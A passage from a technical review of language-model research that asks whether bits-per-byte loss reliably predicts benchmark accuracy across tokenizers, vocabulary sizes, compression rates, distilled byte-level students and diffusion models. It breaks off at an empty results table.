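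A student model that predicts bytes can't directly use the teacher's probabilities for whole tokens, so the researchers add up the probabilities of all the tokens that match the bytes so far. Suppose the student has reached "is", and the teacher gave 0.5 to "isu", 0.125 to "isk" and 0.125 to "is". Without an end-of-token marker, the method ignores "is", because that token has already ended, and gives "u" and "k" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Adding the marker changes the probabilities to 0.67 for "u", 0.17 for "k" and 0.17 for the end of the token, which preserves the teacher's distribution exactly.

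The mismatch appeared at about $1.8 \times 10^{21}$ operations, enough to train the ordinary token model on 220 billion tokens. The table gives values from the paper's fitted curves at this budget. Accuracy is the average over MBPP, Natural Questions (a set of factual questions) and four multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Student | Training | Bits per byte | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Ordinary | 0.982 | 41.9% |
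| Tokens | Distilled | 0.963 | 44.3% |
| Bytes | Ordinary | 0.972 | 37.1% |
| Bytes | Distilled | 0.961 | 38.9% |
| Bytes with marker | Ordinary | 0.979 | 36.7% |
| Bytes with marker | Distilled | 0.967 | 38.8% |

The ordinary token model has the worst BPB of the six but is more accurate than all four byte models. A team choosing by BPB would pick the distilled byte model, which is more than 5 points less accurate than the distilled token model.

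These figures support the conclusion about tokenizers much better than the one about distillation. Distillation improved both BPB and accuracy for every kind of student, and ranking the four byte-level models by BPB gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. At a BPB of 1.0, the fitted curves predict about 39% accuracy for both token-level models and 34% to 35% for all four byte-level models. At that BPB, distillation shifts the curve by less than half a percentage point, while reading bytes instead of tokens lowers it by about 5 points.

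The clearest case against BPB for distilled models comes from extrapolating to unlimited compute. For bytes with a marker, Marathe and colleagues predict that distillation would give a worse BPB than ordinary training (0.898 against 0.889) but higher accuracy (52.4% against 51.6%). This mismatch appears at only one of the three learning rates they tried. The predicted accuracies are also well above 44.6%, the highest average any of their students reached at that learning rate.

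The mismatch between tokens and bytes also depends on the validation text. On a second validation set, all four byte models had a higher BPB than the ordinary token model at the same budget, which agrees with their lower accuracy.

Marathe and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that BPB ignores how a model divides the probability it does not give to the correct token, while multiple-choice accuracy also depends on how much probability the wrong options receive. Models with equal BPB can therefore differ in accuracy, but this does not explain why token models in particular would benefit.

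Their other explanation is that a byte model needs almost five times as much compute to read the same text, so at equal compute it reads about a fifth as much. The extra compute per passage might improve its predictions of spelling and common phrases, but reading less text gives it fewer chances to learn facts. Nobody has tested this directly. Training token and byte models on the same amount of text and comparing them at equal BPB would show whether the difference in accuracy remains.

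## One network trained with 85 tokenizers

The byte and token students read different amounts of text for the same compute, so the tokenizer may not explain the whole gap in their accuracy. A cleaner test keeps the training text fixed and changes the tokenizer. In *TokEval*, a set of tools for evaluating tokenizers, Meister (2026) released a large collection of models that makes this test possible. Schaeffer and Koyejo used 102 of these models, covering 85 tokenizers.

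### What the models share and what still varies

All 102 models have the same 24 layers. According to the release page, *Tokenizer ablations*, they were also trained on the same documents in the same order with the same optimizer settings. About 37% of the text is English web pages, 33% is web pages in 30 other languages, 16% mathematics and 14% code.

The tokenizers differ in the algorithm that builds the vocabulary, the text used to build it, and the rule that first splits text into pieces. Byte-pair encoding (BPE), the most common algorithm, starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. UnigramLM starts from an oversized vocabulary and removes the tokens that contribute least to a simple model of token frequencies. The splitting rule limits what can become a token. For example, it determines whether a token can contain several digits or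 span a line break.

Changing the tokenizer also changes the network and its training. The vocabularies range from 64,000 to 200,000 entries, and each entry needs its own parameters, so the models have between 0.98 and 1.60 billion parameters. The same documents become 9.0 to 10.5 billion tokens, which changes the number of training steps, the compute used per byte and the amount of text that fits in the model's context. The comparison is realistic, because a team that switches tokenizers faces all these changes together, but it can't isolate the effect of where the tokenizer cuts the text.

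### Correlations on the benchmarks' own text

Schaeffer and Koyejo measured bits per byte (BPB) on the text of each benchmark, with every problem followed by its reference answer. One of the four benchmarks, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. A model gets a pair right when it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. For BLiMP, they measured BPB on the grammatical sentences.

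If loss were a good proxy, these correlations would be strongly negative, because lower BPB would go with higher scores.

| Benchmark | Worked examples in the prompt | Correlation of BPB with score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | None | +0.02 | −0.27 to +0.31 |
| MBPP | Three | −0.22 | Includes zero |
| HumanEval | None | −0.28 | Excludes zero |
| GSM8K | Eight | −0.30 | Excludes zero |

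Even on GSM8K, BPB accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in scores. Leaving out the one outlier tokenizer changes no correlation by more than 0.093. Noise in the scores weakens all four correlations, but Schaeffer and Koyejo estimate that this effect is too small to explain why they are so weak.

The mathematics and programming results deserve less weight than the BLiMP result because these models can barely do the tasks. Meister trained five models on this kind of text for about twice as long as usual, and none solved more than 7% of MBPP. When every model scores close to zero, there is little real difference in ability for loss to predict.

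The models score far above chance on BLiMP, and Meister's results include a clear mismatch between BPB and BLiMP accuracy. The table compares BPE and UnigramLM tokenizers that use the same splitting rule and were trained on the same text. BPB is measured on held-out text from the training mixture.

| Splitting rule | BPB, BPE | BPB, UnigramLM | BLiMP, BPE | BLiMP, UnigramLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
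| Modelled on GPT-4o | 0.713 | 0.734 | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Modelled on Claude | 0.716 | 0.736 | 81.6% | 84.1% |
| Digits grouped from the right | 0.714 | 0.734 | 81.3% | 82.8% |

BPE has lower BPB in every comparison, by at least 18 times the standard deviation between repeated runs, but UnigramLM has higher accuracy, by 1.4 to 2.5 points. The UnigramLM tokenizers in the first and last rows share all but 11 of their 128,256 entries, and their models still differ by 0.6 points on BLiMP, so a gap of that size is probably noise. UnigramLM's advantage over BPE is larger and consistent, so a team that chose between them by loss would probably get the model that is slightly worse at judging grammar.

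### Correlations with loss on held-out text

Teams don't usually measure loss on benchmark text. Schaeffer and Koyejo discuss a reply from tokenization researcher Tomasz Limisiewicz, who argues that BPB should be measured on held-out text from the training mixture, where it is "a good early signal of LM performance" but not a perfect one. They tested this claim by computing rank correlations from the BPB figures in the TokEval release, excluding the outlier.

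| Text used for BPB | BLiMP | GSM8K | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out training mixture | +0.11 | −0.65 | −0.16 | −0.26 |
| Code | +0.17 | −0.59 | −0.18 | −0.31 |
| Text in many languages | +0.31 | −0.14 | +0.36 | −0.04 |

The correlation of −0.65 on GSM8K is by far the strongest, with an interval from −0.78 to −0.47. Schaeffer and Koyejo discount it because, over the same tokenizers, BPB on the GSM8K text itself has a rank correlation of only −0.22 with the score. The correlation with held-out BPB must therefore reflect something other than how well a model predicts GSM8K solutions. They also point out that the sign of these correlations can depend on the text. On multilingual text, the tokenizers with higher BPB had higher scores on BLiMP and MBPP.

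That objection is good if BPB is supposed to measure mathematical ability. It is weaker if BPB is only a proxy, because a proxy only has to rank the candidates correctly. The held-out mixture is also the text a team would normally use, so nobody had to search for a text that gave a good result. The GSM8K figure is therefore evidence for Limisiewicz's view, although it comes from one of four benchmarks and from models that do poorly on it.

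When two tokenizers' GSM8K scores differed by less than the standard deviation between runs, the one with the lower held-out BPB scored higher 61% of the time. No proxy could predict the order of such close scores much better, because that order is partly due to chance.

### Which part of the loss a tokenizer changes

Schaeffer and Koyejo measured the format and decision terms of correct-answer loss on 49 models. Only the decision term reflects the choice among the answer options. Of the 49 models, 33 come from TokEval and cover 24 tokenizers. The other 16 come from TokSuite, where every model was trained on 100 billion tokens with one of 14 tokenizers.

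They scored each model on four benchmarks, by option letter and by answer text, which gives sixteen conditions across the two collections. In each condition, they fitted a line relating the decision term to correct-answer BPB across tokenizers. A slope of 0.08 means that when one tokenizer's BPB is 0.100 higher than another's, the decision term is typically 0.008 higher and the format term 0.092 higher. The table gives the slopes for answer text.

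| Benchmark | TokSuite | TokEval |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| HellaSwag | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| GPQA | 0.19 | 0.25 |

The slope is below one half in all sixteen conditions, so most of the difference in BPB between tokenizers is in the format term. The 95% interval extends above one half only for HellaSwag answer text.

The eight option-letter conditions add little to this because every model scored at chance on letters. The decision term therefore stayed near its value for guessing, whatever the tokenizer. On MMLU letters, it made up 75% to 83% of the BPB but had a slope of 0.05 or less. Those slopes would be about the same whether or not loss predicts accuracy in models that can use the letters.

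A small slope also doesn't prove that BPB ranks tokenizers badly, since a small decision term could still rise and fall with the total. Schaeffer and Koyejo's rank correlations with accuracy across the 24 TokEval tokenizers are a more direct test.

| Benchmark, scored by answer text | Decision term and accuracy | Correct-answer BPB and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | −0.94 | −0.81 |
| ARC-Easy | −0.89 | −0.37 |
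| MMLU | −0.43 | −0.47 |

On ARC-Easy, the format term hides most of the relationship between bits per byte (BPB) and accuracy. On HellaSwag, BPB ranks the tokenizers well, even though about half of the difference in BPB comes from format.

HellaSwag may be a special case because people wrote its correct endings, while an older language model wrote the wrong ones. A model that gets better at predicting human writing will lower its loss more on the correct endings than on the wrong ones, even if it understands the passage no better. Schaeffer and Koyejo checked this by removing the passage and scoring the endings alone. The models still picked the right ending 31% of the time, against 36% with the passage and 25% by chance, and the decision term kept about 95% of its slope. This probably helps explain why HellaSwag accuracy follows loss so closely in many other comparisons, and it makes HellaSwag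 a poor choice as the only test of whether loss predicts accuracy.

### The untrained-model test

To test whether BPB favours some tokenizers over others, Schaeffer and Koyejo used models that have learned nothing and give all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary the same probability. Under common ways of setting the initial parameters, a newly created network is very close to this. Each token then costs $\log_2 V$ bits, so

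$$\text{BPB} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \log_2 V$$

A larger vocabulary raises the loss per token but reduces the number of tokens. The figures for BPE on English web text show that these effects don't cancel out.

| Vocabulary size | Bits per token | Bytes per token | BPB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 8.00 |
| 24,114 | 14.6 | 4.5 | 3.24 |
| 1,048,576 | 20.0 | 5.1 | 3.93 |

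Bits per byte (BPB) is lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, although none of the models has acquired any knowledge. The best vocabulary size by BPB is about 8,000 tokens for code, 500 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian. For Chinese, BPB doesn't reach a minimum with vocabularies of up to a million tokens.

On MMLU, bits per byte (BPB) on the option letters changes with vocabulary size, but accuracy stays at 22.95% because the options tie or the first one scores highest. The program scores a space and a letter, which is two bytes. With a vocabulary of 256, that takes two tokens of 8 bits each, or 8 BPB. Once the vocabulary reaches 413, each of the four letters and its space form a single token, and BPB falls to its minimum of 4.34. It then rises with the logarithm of the vocabulary size, to 10.00 at about a million tokens.

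The tokenization algorithm matters as well as the vocabulary size. Liu, Hayase and colleagues (2025) developed SuperBPE, which first learns ordinary tokens and then longer ones that can span several words, such as "by the way". Untrained models score 0.88 BPB lower on English with their SuperBPE tokenizer than with their BPE tokenizer, both with vocabularies of 200,000 tokens.

The advantage arises because these algorithms learn their vocabularies from text. If a tokenizer instead cuts text into $k$-byte blocks and has a token for every possible block, an untrained model scores exactly 8 bits per byte for any $k$.

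### Why no metric meets three reasonable conditions

Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that replacing BPB with a better metric cannot solve the problem completely. They consider three conditions:

1. With the tokenizer fixed, a model that matches the true distribution of the text has a better expected score than any model that does not.
2. Two models that give every text the same probability get the same score, however their tokenizers cut the text.
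3. Untrained models get the same score under every tokenizer.

Suppose the untrained models for tokenizers A and B make different predictions, and the text comes from the distribution that untrained model A predicts. A third model could use tokenizer A but copy the predictions of untrained model B. Untrained model A must score better than this copy, because only untrained model A matches the true distribution. The copy must score the same as untrained model B, because they make the same predictions. Untrained model A therefore scores better than untrained model B, so the two cannot tie as the third condition requires.

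For example, suppose a language has only four texts, "aa", "ab", "ba" and "bb". Tokenizer A reads single letters, so its untrained model gives each text a probability of 1/4. Tokenizer B also has a token for "aa". If its untrained model treats its three tokens equally and can only produce valid two-letter texts, it gives "aa" a probability of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. When all four texts are equally common, the expected loss is 2 bits with A and 2.19 bits with B. When "aa" makes up half of the texts and the rest are equally common, the expected loss is 2 bits with A and 1.79 bits with B. Adding the "aa" token makes the untrained model give "aa" a higher probability, which lowers the expected loss if "aa" is common enough.

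The proof assumes that some model can make the copied predictions exactly, which a network of limited size might not be able to do. This matters little in practice, because the theorem already applies to how BPB treats any two tokenizers with different untrained predictions. BPB meets the first two conditions and fails the third. Subtracting each tokenizer's untrained score would make untrained models tie, but it would also give different scores to models with equal predictions. The unigram-normalised loss, which some researchers use to choose a vocabulary size, has the same drawback. Accuracy fails the first condition, since many different predictions lead to the same answers.

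### Whether untrained models ought to tie

The third condition is the easiest to give up. A tokenizer that has learned common strings from gigabytes of text contains information about that text, and an untrained model that uses it gives ordinary text a higher probability. This advantage should count if a team wants to know how well a tokenizer and a model encode text together. Schaeffer and Koyejo accept that BPB measures this combined performance well. A tie would be the right result only if the team wanted to know how much the network itself had learned.

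The advantage also seems to shrink a great deal in training. In Meister's tables, the BPE and UnigramLM tokenizers with the GPT-4o splitting rule average 4.28 and 3.51 bytes per token on web text in 31 languages. Each tokenizer has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so untrained models would score roughly 4.0 and 4.8 BPB, a gap of about 0.9. After training, the gap on the validation text was 0.02. The comparison is rough because the two texts differ, but a network evidently learns most of what the better vocabulary supplied at the start.

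The untrained-model test therefore shows that BPB is not neutral between tokenizers, but it does not reliably indicate the size of any bias between trained models. The theorem also does not imply that BPB will rank trained models wrongly by accuracy. Evidence for that has to come from the correlations across trained models.

### Features of a tokenizer that predict scores

Meister wanted to know whether developers could judge a tokenizer without training a model. The study compared 14 features of up to 29 tokenizers with the BPB and benchmark scores of the models trained with them. BPB and accuracy correlated with different features. The best predictor of BPB on 31 languages was how evenly a text uses the vocabulary, with a rank correlation of −0.80, but this feature did not significantly predict BLiMP or MBPP scores.

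Only the handling of digits significantly predicted BLiMP scores (−0.51), which is odd because BLiMP tests grammar. Meister's explanation is that digit handling is a proxy for the tokenization algorithm. The UnigramLM tokenizers have no multi-digit tokens, and their models happen to do well on BLiMP.

For MBPP, the only significant predictor was how well tokens line up with the parts of a program (+0.61). Meister traces this to line breaks. The result is from a second set of models, trained on about 20 billion tokens of mathematics and code, which can solve some of the programming problems. The table shows two pairs of these models. The MinGram tokenizers, which use an algorithm similar to UnigramLM, differ only in whether a token may run across a line break.

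| Tokenizer | BPB on code | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinGram, tokens may cross line breaks | 0.379 | 1.6% | 17.7% |
| MinGram, tokens stop at line breaks | 0.383 | 21.6% | 15.2% |
| UnigramLM, GPT-4o splitting rule | 0.399 | 0.0% | 13.4% |
| UnigramLM, Claude splitting rule | 0.403 | 22.2% | 14.6% |

In both pairs, the model with the slightly lower BPB almost completely fails MBPP. MBPP scores vary by 6.4 points between repeated runs, so one such pair could be partly luck, but the pattern is general. Among 18 models, those whose tokenizers have tokens that join punctuation to a following line break averaged 7.5% on MBPP, and the others averaged 22.6%.

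On HumanEval, which also tests programming, the scores within each pair differ by only two to four problems out of 164. The MBPP failures therefore probably come from trouble with that benchmark's prompt or answer format, not from an inability to program. Line breaks make up a small share of a program's bytes, so trouble with them barely affects average loss, even though the benchmark marks the whole answer wrong.

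Meister's table also allows a check on models that score above the floor. Across the 22 of these custom tokenizers that can represent every byte, the rank correlation between BPB on code and accuracy works out at +0.02 for MBPP and −0.54 for HumanEval, which is zero-shot. The HumanEval correlation supports loss as a proxy considerably more than the −0.28 from the weaker models. But the models' scores span a very narrow range, from 22 to 29 problems solved, and the correlation weakens to −0.31 without the three UnigramLM tokenizers, which have both high BPB and low scores.

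### Other comparisons of tokenizers

Liu, Hayase and colleagues compared SuperBPE with BPE in 8-billion-parameter models with the same vocabulary size and training compute. SuperBPE raised average accuracy on 30 tasks by 4.0 points and accuracy on MMLU by 8.2 points. They also found that BPB and task performance did not always rank their models in the same order. They suggest that the tokens that decide a task tend to be among the hardest to predict, and an average over all tokens can hide how well a model predicts them.

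In TokEval, by contrast, with the GPT-4o splitting rule, SuperBPE did worse than BPE on both loss (0.724 BPB against 0.713) and accuracy (80.4% on BLiMP against 82.0%). The two studies used different models and tasks, and they held different quantities fixed. Longer tokens let a model train on more text when compute is fixed, but they give it fewer training steps when the documents are fixed.

In *Objective vs. Search*, Yavuz, Meister and Pimentel (2026) examined why BPE and UnigramLM differ. BPE builds a vocabulary by merging tokens to minimize token count, while UnigramLM prunes a larger vocabulary to maximize likelihood under its simple frequency model. The researchers also tested the two missing combinations, merging to maximize likelihood and pruning to minimize token count. Merging gave lower BPB in most settings with either objective. Neither the method nor the objective made a consistent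 difference on BLiMP. UnigramLM's advantage on BLiMP in TokEval may therefore depend on the setup, but in both studies a clear ranking by BPB did not hold on this grammar benchmark.

A weak correlation may partly reflect how little accuracy varies between tokenizers. Lotz, Lopes and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of tokenizer had a negligible effect on English tasks but a consistent one in multilingual settings, where loss may be a more useful predictor. Meister related nine tokenizer features to scores on MultiBLiMP, a grammar test that covered 24 of the training languages. Five features had significant effects, and each of those associated with higher BPB was also associated with lower accuracy. The effects were small, at most half a percentage point for a typical difference in a feature, and Meister did not directly correlate BPB with MultiBLiMP accuracy.

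## Choosing vocabulary size and compression rate by loss

Bits per byte (BPB) was only weakly related to most benchmark scores across the 85 tokenizers, but developers still use loss to choose a vocabulary size or an average number of bytes per token. Two large studies that did this reached opposite conclusions. In *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that larger models need larger vocabularies, which make tokens longer. In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) found that the best token length falls slowly as training compute grows.

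### The case for larger vocabularies

Tao and colleagues trained next-token models of six sizes, with 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters outside the vocabulary layers. Within each size, they varied the vocabulary from about 4,000 to 96,000 tokens. They estimated the best vocabulary size in three ways, with similar results. The number of vocabulary parameters should grow roughly as the 0.83 power of the number of other parameters, so when the rest of the model is ten times as large, the vocabulary should have almost seven times as many parameters. For Llama 2 70B, they recommended at least 216,000 tokens, compared with the 32,000 Meta had used.

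The argument depends on two effects. A larger vocabulary cuts text into fewer tokens, so the same compute covers more text, but each prediction takes more compute because the output layer needs a set of parameters for every token in the vocabulary. The table applies the paper's compute formula to the smallest and largest of the six model sizes when the vocabulary grows from 4,096 to 96,256 tokens.

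| | 33 million parameters | 1.13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Output-layer parameters, before and after | 2 million, 49 million | 8 million, 197 million |
| Change in compute per token | +134% | +17% |
| Change in tokens per character | −30% | −30% |
| Change in compute per character | +64% | −18% |

In the small model, the larger output layer adds more computation than the shorter token sequences save, but in the large model it adds less. Very large vocabularies also contain many tokens that appear too rarely in training for a model to learn them well.

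### Unigram-normalised loss

Loss per token can't choose a vocabulary size. In one test, Tao and colleagues held the rest of the network fixed and found that the models with higher loss per token did better on seven benchmarks. They therefore used the unigram-normalised loss, which compares each prediction with the token's overall frequency $u(x_i)$:

$$L_u = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \frac{p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})}{u(x_i)}$$

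Unigram-normalised loss is the model's loss per token minus the loss of a unigram model, which ignores context and gives each token a probability equal to its average frequency. It is negative for any useful model. In the same test, lower unigram-normalised loss went with better benchmark results, as it should for a proxy.

The measure still depends on the tokenizer, as Schaeffer and Koyejo show by rewriting it (here in bits):

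$$L_u = \text{bytes per token} \times (\text{BPB of the model} - \text{BPB of the unigram model})$$

All three quantities on the right change with the tokenizer. In this invented example, two models give a text the same probability but get different scores.

| | Tokenizer A | Tokenizer B |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes per token | 4 | 5 |
| Model's BPB | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model's loss (bits per token) | 4.0 | 5.0 |
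| Unigram model's loss (bits per token) | 10.4 | 11.3 |
| Unigram-normalised loss | −6.4 | −6.3 |

Tao and colleagues supported their measure by showing a 0.989 correlation with bits per character, which is BPB computed per character instead of per byte. Schaeffer and Koyejo read the 56 points off the published plot and labelled each with its model size. Nearly all of the correlation arises because larger models do better on both measures. Within a single size, where only the vocabulary varies, the correlation ranged from −0.61 to +0.48. When each size's mean was subtracted from both measures, it was 0.057.

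The two measures also reach their minimums at different vocabulary sizes. Unigram-normalised loss was lowest with a vocabulary of between 10,240 and 48,128 tokens, depending on model size. Bits per character was lowest at 96,256 tokens for every model size, but that was the largest vocabulary tested, so the minimum may lie at a larger one.

That last result probably overstates the case for huge vocabularies. Tao and colleagues describe training models of one size for the same number of steps, then interpolating to compare them at equal compute. If the plotted losses come from the final step, the models with larger vocabularies had trained on more text and used more compute. Even so, both measures come from the same runs, so a team would have chosen a different vocabulary depending on which measure it trusted.

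### Testing the predicted vocabulary on benchmarks

Tao and colleagues also trained larger models, with 2.87 billion parameters outside the vocabulary, to check their predictions against zero-shot accuracy. At each of three compute budgets, they compared a 32,000-token vocabulary with one of the size they derived from their loss formula, averaging accuracy over seven benchmarks.

| Training compute (operations) | Recommended vocabulary | Accuracy with 32,000 tokens | Accuracy with recommended vocabulary |
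|---|---|---|---|
| $2.8 \times 10^{20}$ | 24,000 | 43.2% | 43.9% |
| $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ | 35,000 | 47.9% | 48.5% |
| $2.3 \times 10^{21}$ | 43,000 | 50.3% | 51.6% |

The recommended vocabulary scored higher in all three comparisons, but the margins are small. The difference between two of these averages has a standard error of up to about 0.7 points from the choice of questions, based on the errors reported for each benchmark. Only the last gain is clearly larger than that, and each average comes from a single trained model.

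Schaeffer and Koyejo raise two further objections to the middle comparison. First, the loss formula predicts a difference of only 0.000045 nats per token between vocabularies of 32,000 and 35,000 tokens, which is no reason to expect a gain in accuracy. Second, they found a units error in the released fitting code. Correcting it lowers the recommended vocabulary from 35,000 to about 20,000 tokens, and the formula then predicts that 35,000 is slightly worse than 32,000. The corrected figure is very uncertain, since formulas with the optimum anywhere from 10,000 to 64,000 fit the data almost equally well. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether loss can be used to choose a vocabulary size, because the two models should have had practically the same loss.

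### Changing token length without changing the vocabulary

With ordinary tokenizers, longer tokens usually require a larger vocabulary, so their effect is hard to separate from that of a larger output layer. Limisiewicz and colleagues avoided this problem by using the Byte Latent Transformer, a model that reads and predicts single bytes but does most of its computation on groups of bytes, called latent tokens. A small encoder turns each group into one vector, a large central network processes the vectors, and a small decoder uses the output to predict the next byte.

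A new group starts where the next byte is hard to predict. The first letter of a word is usually harder to predict than the last few, so groups often start near the beginnings of words. Raising the threshold for "hard to predict" makes the groups fewer and longer without changing the vocabulary or the number of parameters. This let the researchers set the compression rate to 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 12 bytes per token.

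They trained 988 of these models on English text, with compute budgets from $5 \times 10^{18}$ to $2 \times 10^{21}$ operations. At a higher compression rate, the central network runs fewer times per byte, and the saved compute can be used for a larger model or more text. For each budget and rate, they searched for the model size with the lowest loss. The best ratio stayed close to 60 bytes of training text per parameter at every compression rate. The usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter therefore holds only for tokenizers whose tokens are about the usual length.

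The lowest loss at each setting follows this fitted law, where $C$ is training compute and $T$ is the compression rate:

$$L^*(C, T) = 3342\,C^{-0.206} + 0.032\,\ln^2\!\left(\frac{C^{0.035}\,T}{18.2}\right) + 0.70$$

The first term falls as compute grows, and the last is a floor. The middle term is the penalty for a poor compression rate, and it is zero when $T = 18.2 / C^{0.035}$. The optimal $T$ is 3.69 bytes per token at $10^{20}$ operations and 3.33 at $2 \times 10^{21}$ (the rounded constants in the formula give slightly lower values). The table shows the lowest measured BPB.

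| Bytes per token | $10^{19}$ operations | $10^{20}$ operations | $2 \times 10^{21}$ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1790 | 1.0158 | 0.8741 |
| 2 | 1.1178 | 0.9694 | 0.8491 |
| 4 | 1.1025 | 0.9601 | 0.8483 |
| 6 | 1.1095 | 0.9631 | 0.8543 |
| 8 | 1.1272 | 0.9751 | 0.8650 |
| 12 | 1.1598 | 0.9993 | 0.8844 |

At the largest budget, the loss gap of 0.0167 between 4 and 8 bytes per token is equivalent to almost doubling compute, because models at 4 bytes reached a loss of 0.8686 with half as much. The gap of 0.0008 between 2 and 4 bytes is best treated as a tie, because the law's typical error was about ten times larger, at 0.0086, when the researchers fitted it to smaller budgets and used it to predict losses at the largest one. Loss is still a good enough guide to rule out 1 or 12 bytes per token.

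The 320 subword models followed a similar pattern. To shorten tokens without shrinking the output layer, Limisiewicz and colleagues disabled 75% or 90% of the vocabulary in Llama 3's tokenizer but kept the unused parameters. At $10^{19}$ operations, BPB was 0.018 lower with the full tokenizer (4.57 bytes per token) than with 90% of the vocabulary disabled (3.71). This advantage shrank with each increase in budget, and at the largest budget the full tokenizer was 0.001 BPB worse. Because that final difference is tiny, the steady trend is better evidence for shorter tokens at scale.

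### Whether the better compression rate is also more accurate

Limisiewicz and colleagues tested some of the byte-latent models from the largest budget on three benchmarks. On zero-shot HellaSwag, a model with 3.3 billion parameters and 4 bytes per token scored 70.6%, and one with 6.7 billion parameters and 8 bytes per token scored 68.6%. The two use about the same compute to run. The comparison somewhat favors the 8-byte model, because its size is near the best that the fitted laws predict for this budget, while the 4-byte model is smaller than its predicted best of about 4.7 billion parameters.

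On ARC-Challenge, models with 4 bytes per token also did better than models with 8. On ARC-Easy, the two groups scored about the same, and the highest score came from a model with 8. The researchers suggest that the extra computation from shorter tokens helps with harder questions.

Accuracy agreed with loss on two benchmarks and showed no clear difference on the third. This mildly supports using loss as a guide when the difference in loss is equivalent to almost doubling compute. But the evidence covers one budget and mainly two compression rates, and HellaSwag tends to follow loss unusually closely. The researchers don't discuss how accuracy compares between 2 and 4 bytes per token, where loss is tied and a team would most need another way to choose.

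Limisiewicz and colleagues report only loss for the subword models. At the largest budget, SuperBPE, with 6.16 bytes per token, had a higher BPB than ordinary BPE (0.8582 against 0.8479), so a team choosing by loss would reject it. But SuperBPE was more accurate than BPE in the 8-billion-parameter models described earlier, and Limisiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy in that work rose with compression even where BPB got worse.

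### Why the two studies disagree

Schaeffer and Koyejo write that the two studies leave their contradiction unexplained. Limisiewicz and colleagues do propose three causes in an appendix, although they don't test them separately.

The main factor is the cost of the vocabulary layers. In Tao's experiments, small models do best with small vocabularies, largely because the output layer uses so much of their compute. This effect weakens as models grow, so the best vocabulary gets larger. In the byte-latent models, the cost hardly changes with token length, so the effect is absent even in small models. If this explanation is right, the best vocabulary should stop growing once the output layer is a negligible share of the model.

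The range of token lengths also differs. Tao's formula gives about 3.0 to 4.3 characters per token for vocabularies of 4,096 to 96,256 tokens, a range too narrow to show loss rising again at 6 or 8.

The third cause is the length of the evaluation context. Tao and colleagues used sequences of 2,048 tokens for every vocabulary, which is about 6,200 characters with the smallest vocabulary and about 8,800 with the largest. The longer context lowers the average loss, which favours large vocabularies. Limisiewicz and colleagues instead gave every model 8,192 bytes of context. Matching by tokens is defensible if the finished model will have a fixed token limit, since longer tokens then fit more text into its context. But most multiple-choice questions are far shorter than 6,000 characters, so a lower loss gained this way is unlikely to bring higher zero-shot accuracy.

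The choice of measure doesn't explain the conflict. Limisiewicz and colleagues used BPB, and the closest equivalent in Tao's data, bits per character, favours even larger vocabularies than the unigram-normalised loss does.

The two recommendations differ little in token length. Expanding the vocabulary from 32,000 to 216,000 tokens lengthens the average token only from about 4.0 to 4.4 characters. At $2 \times 10^{21}$ operations, the byte-latent law predicts that using 4.4 bytes per token instead of 3.3 raises loss by about 0.003 BPB. The tokenizer's effect on accuracy could easily outweigh such a small difference in loss.

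A smaller study seems to support Tao's result. In *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization*, Mittal, Gubrani and Kakollu (2026) found the lowest BPB with a vocabulary of 16,384 tokens in models of roughly 100 million parameters, and with 65,536 in models of 1.3 to 2.3 billion. But the larger models trained for only 5,000 steps, or about 160 million tokens, and ended with a higher BPB than the small ones. That comparison covered only three vocabularies, and their BPB differed by less than 1%.

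Mittal and colleagues conclude that developers can choose a vocabulary size based on what the model costs to run, with no loss of quality. In their calculations, the cheapest size was about 32,000 tokens for a model that serves one request at a time, and 131,000 or more for one that serves 64 or more at once. But they didn't measure accuracy, and Meister's programming results showed that models with nearly equal BPB can score very differently.

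### Whether the best tokenizer carries over to diffusion models

All of these recommendations come from next-token models. Lee, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling*, tested whether the choice of tokenizer has the same effect on masked diffusion models. They trained next-token and masked diffusion models with up to 1.2 billion parameters, using either single bytes or Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 subword tokens, and compared them by BPB at equal compute.

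Subword tokens gave lower loss than bytes for both objectives, but the advantage was much larger for diffusion. To reach a BPB of 1.0, a next-token model needed 7.9 times as much compute with bytes as with subwords, and a diffusion model was projected to need 20.5 times as much. For next-token models, the factor fell to 2.3 at a BPB of 0.8. Extending the fitted curves, Lee and colleagues predict that bytes will match subwords at about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations in next-token models and $4.2 \times 10^{26}$ in diffusion models. Between those two amounts of compute, bytes would be the better choice for next-token models and subwords for diffusion models. But the diffusion figure is about 200,000 times the compute of their largest run, so it shows little more than that the gap is closing slowly.

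Their explanation is that a next-token model always sees the preceding bytes, and the first few bytes of a word make the rest easy to predict, so the model can learn something like subwords for itself. Random masking breaks words into scattered bytes that mean little alone. To test this, they trained next-token models on text in a shuffled order. Shuffling a whole sequence harmed byte models much more than subword models, but shuffling only within blocks of eight bytes did less damage. They also tried to fix the problem by masking all the bytes of a subword together, but this made the diffusion model's loss worse.

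Part of the diffusion gap could also come from the likelihood bound. A byte model has about four times as many positions to fill in as a subword model, and its bound may be looser. Lee and colleagues did not measure this.

The table gives zero-shot accuracy at about $2 \times 10^{20}$ operations, averaged over seven benchmarks and again without BoolQ. One diffusion model scored 44.9% on BoolQ, below the 50% expected from guessing.

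| Model | Next-token | Diffusion | Next-token, no BoolQ | Diffusion, no BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
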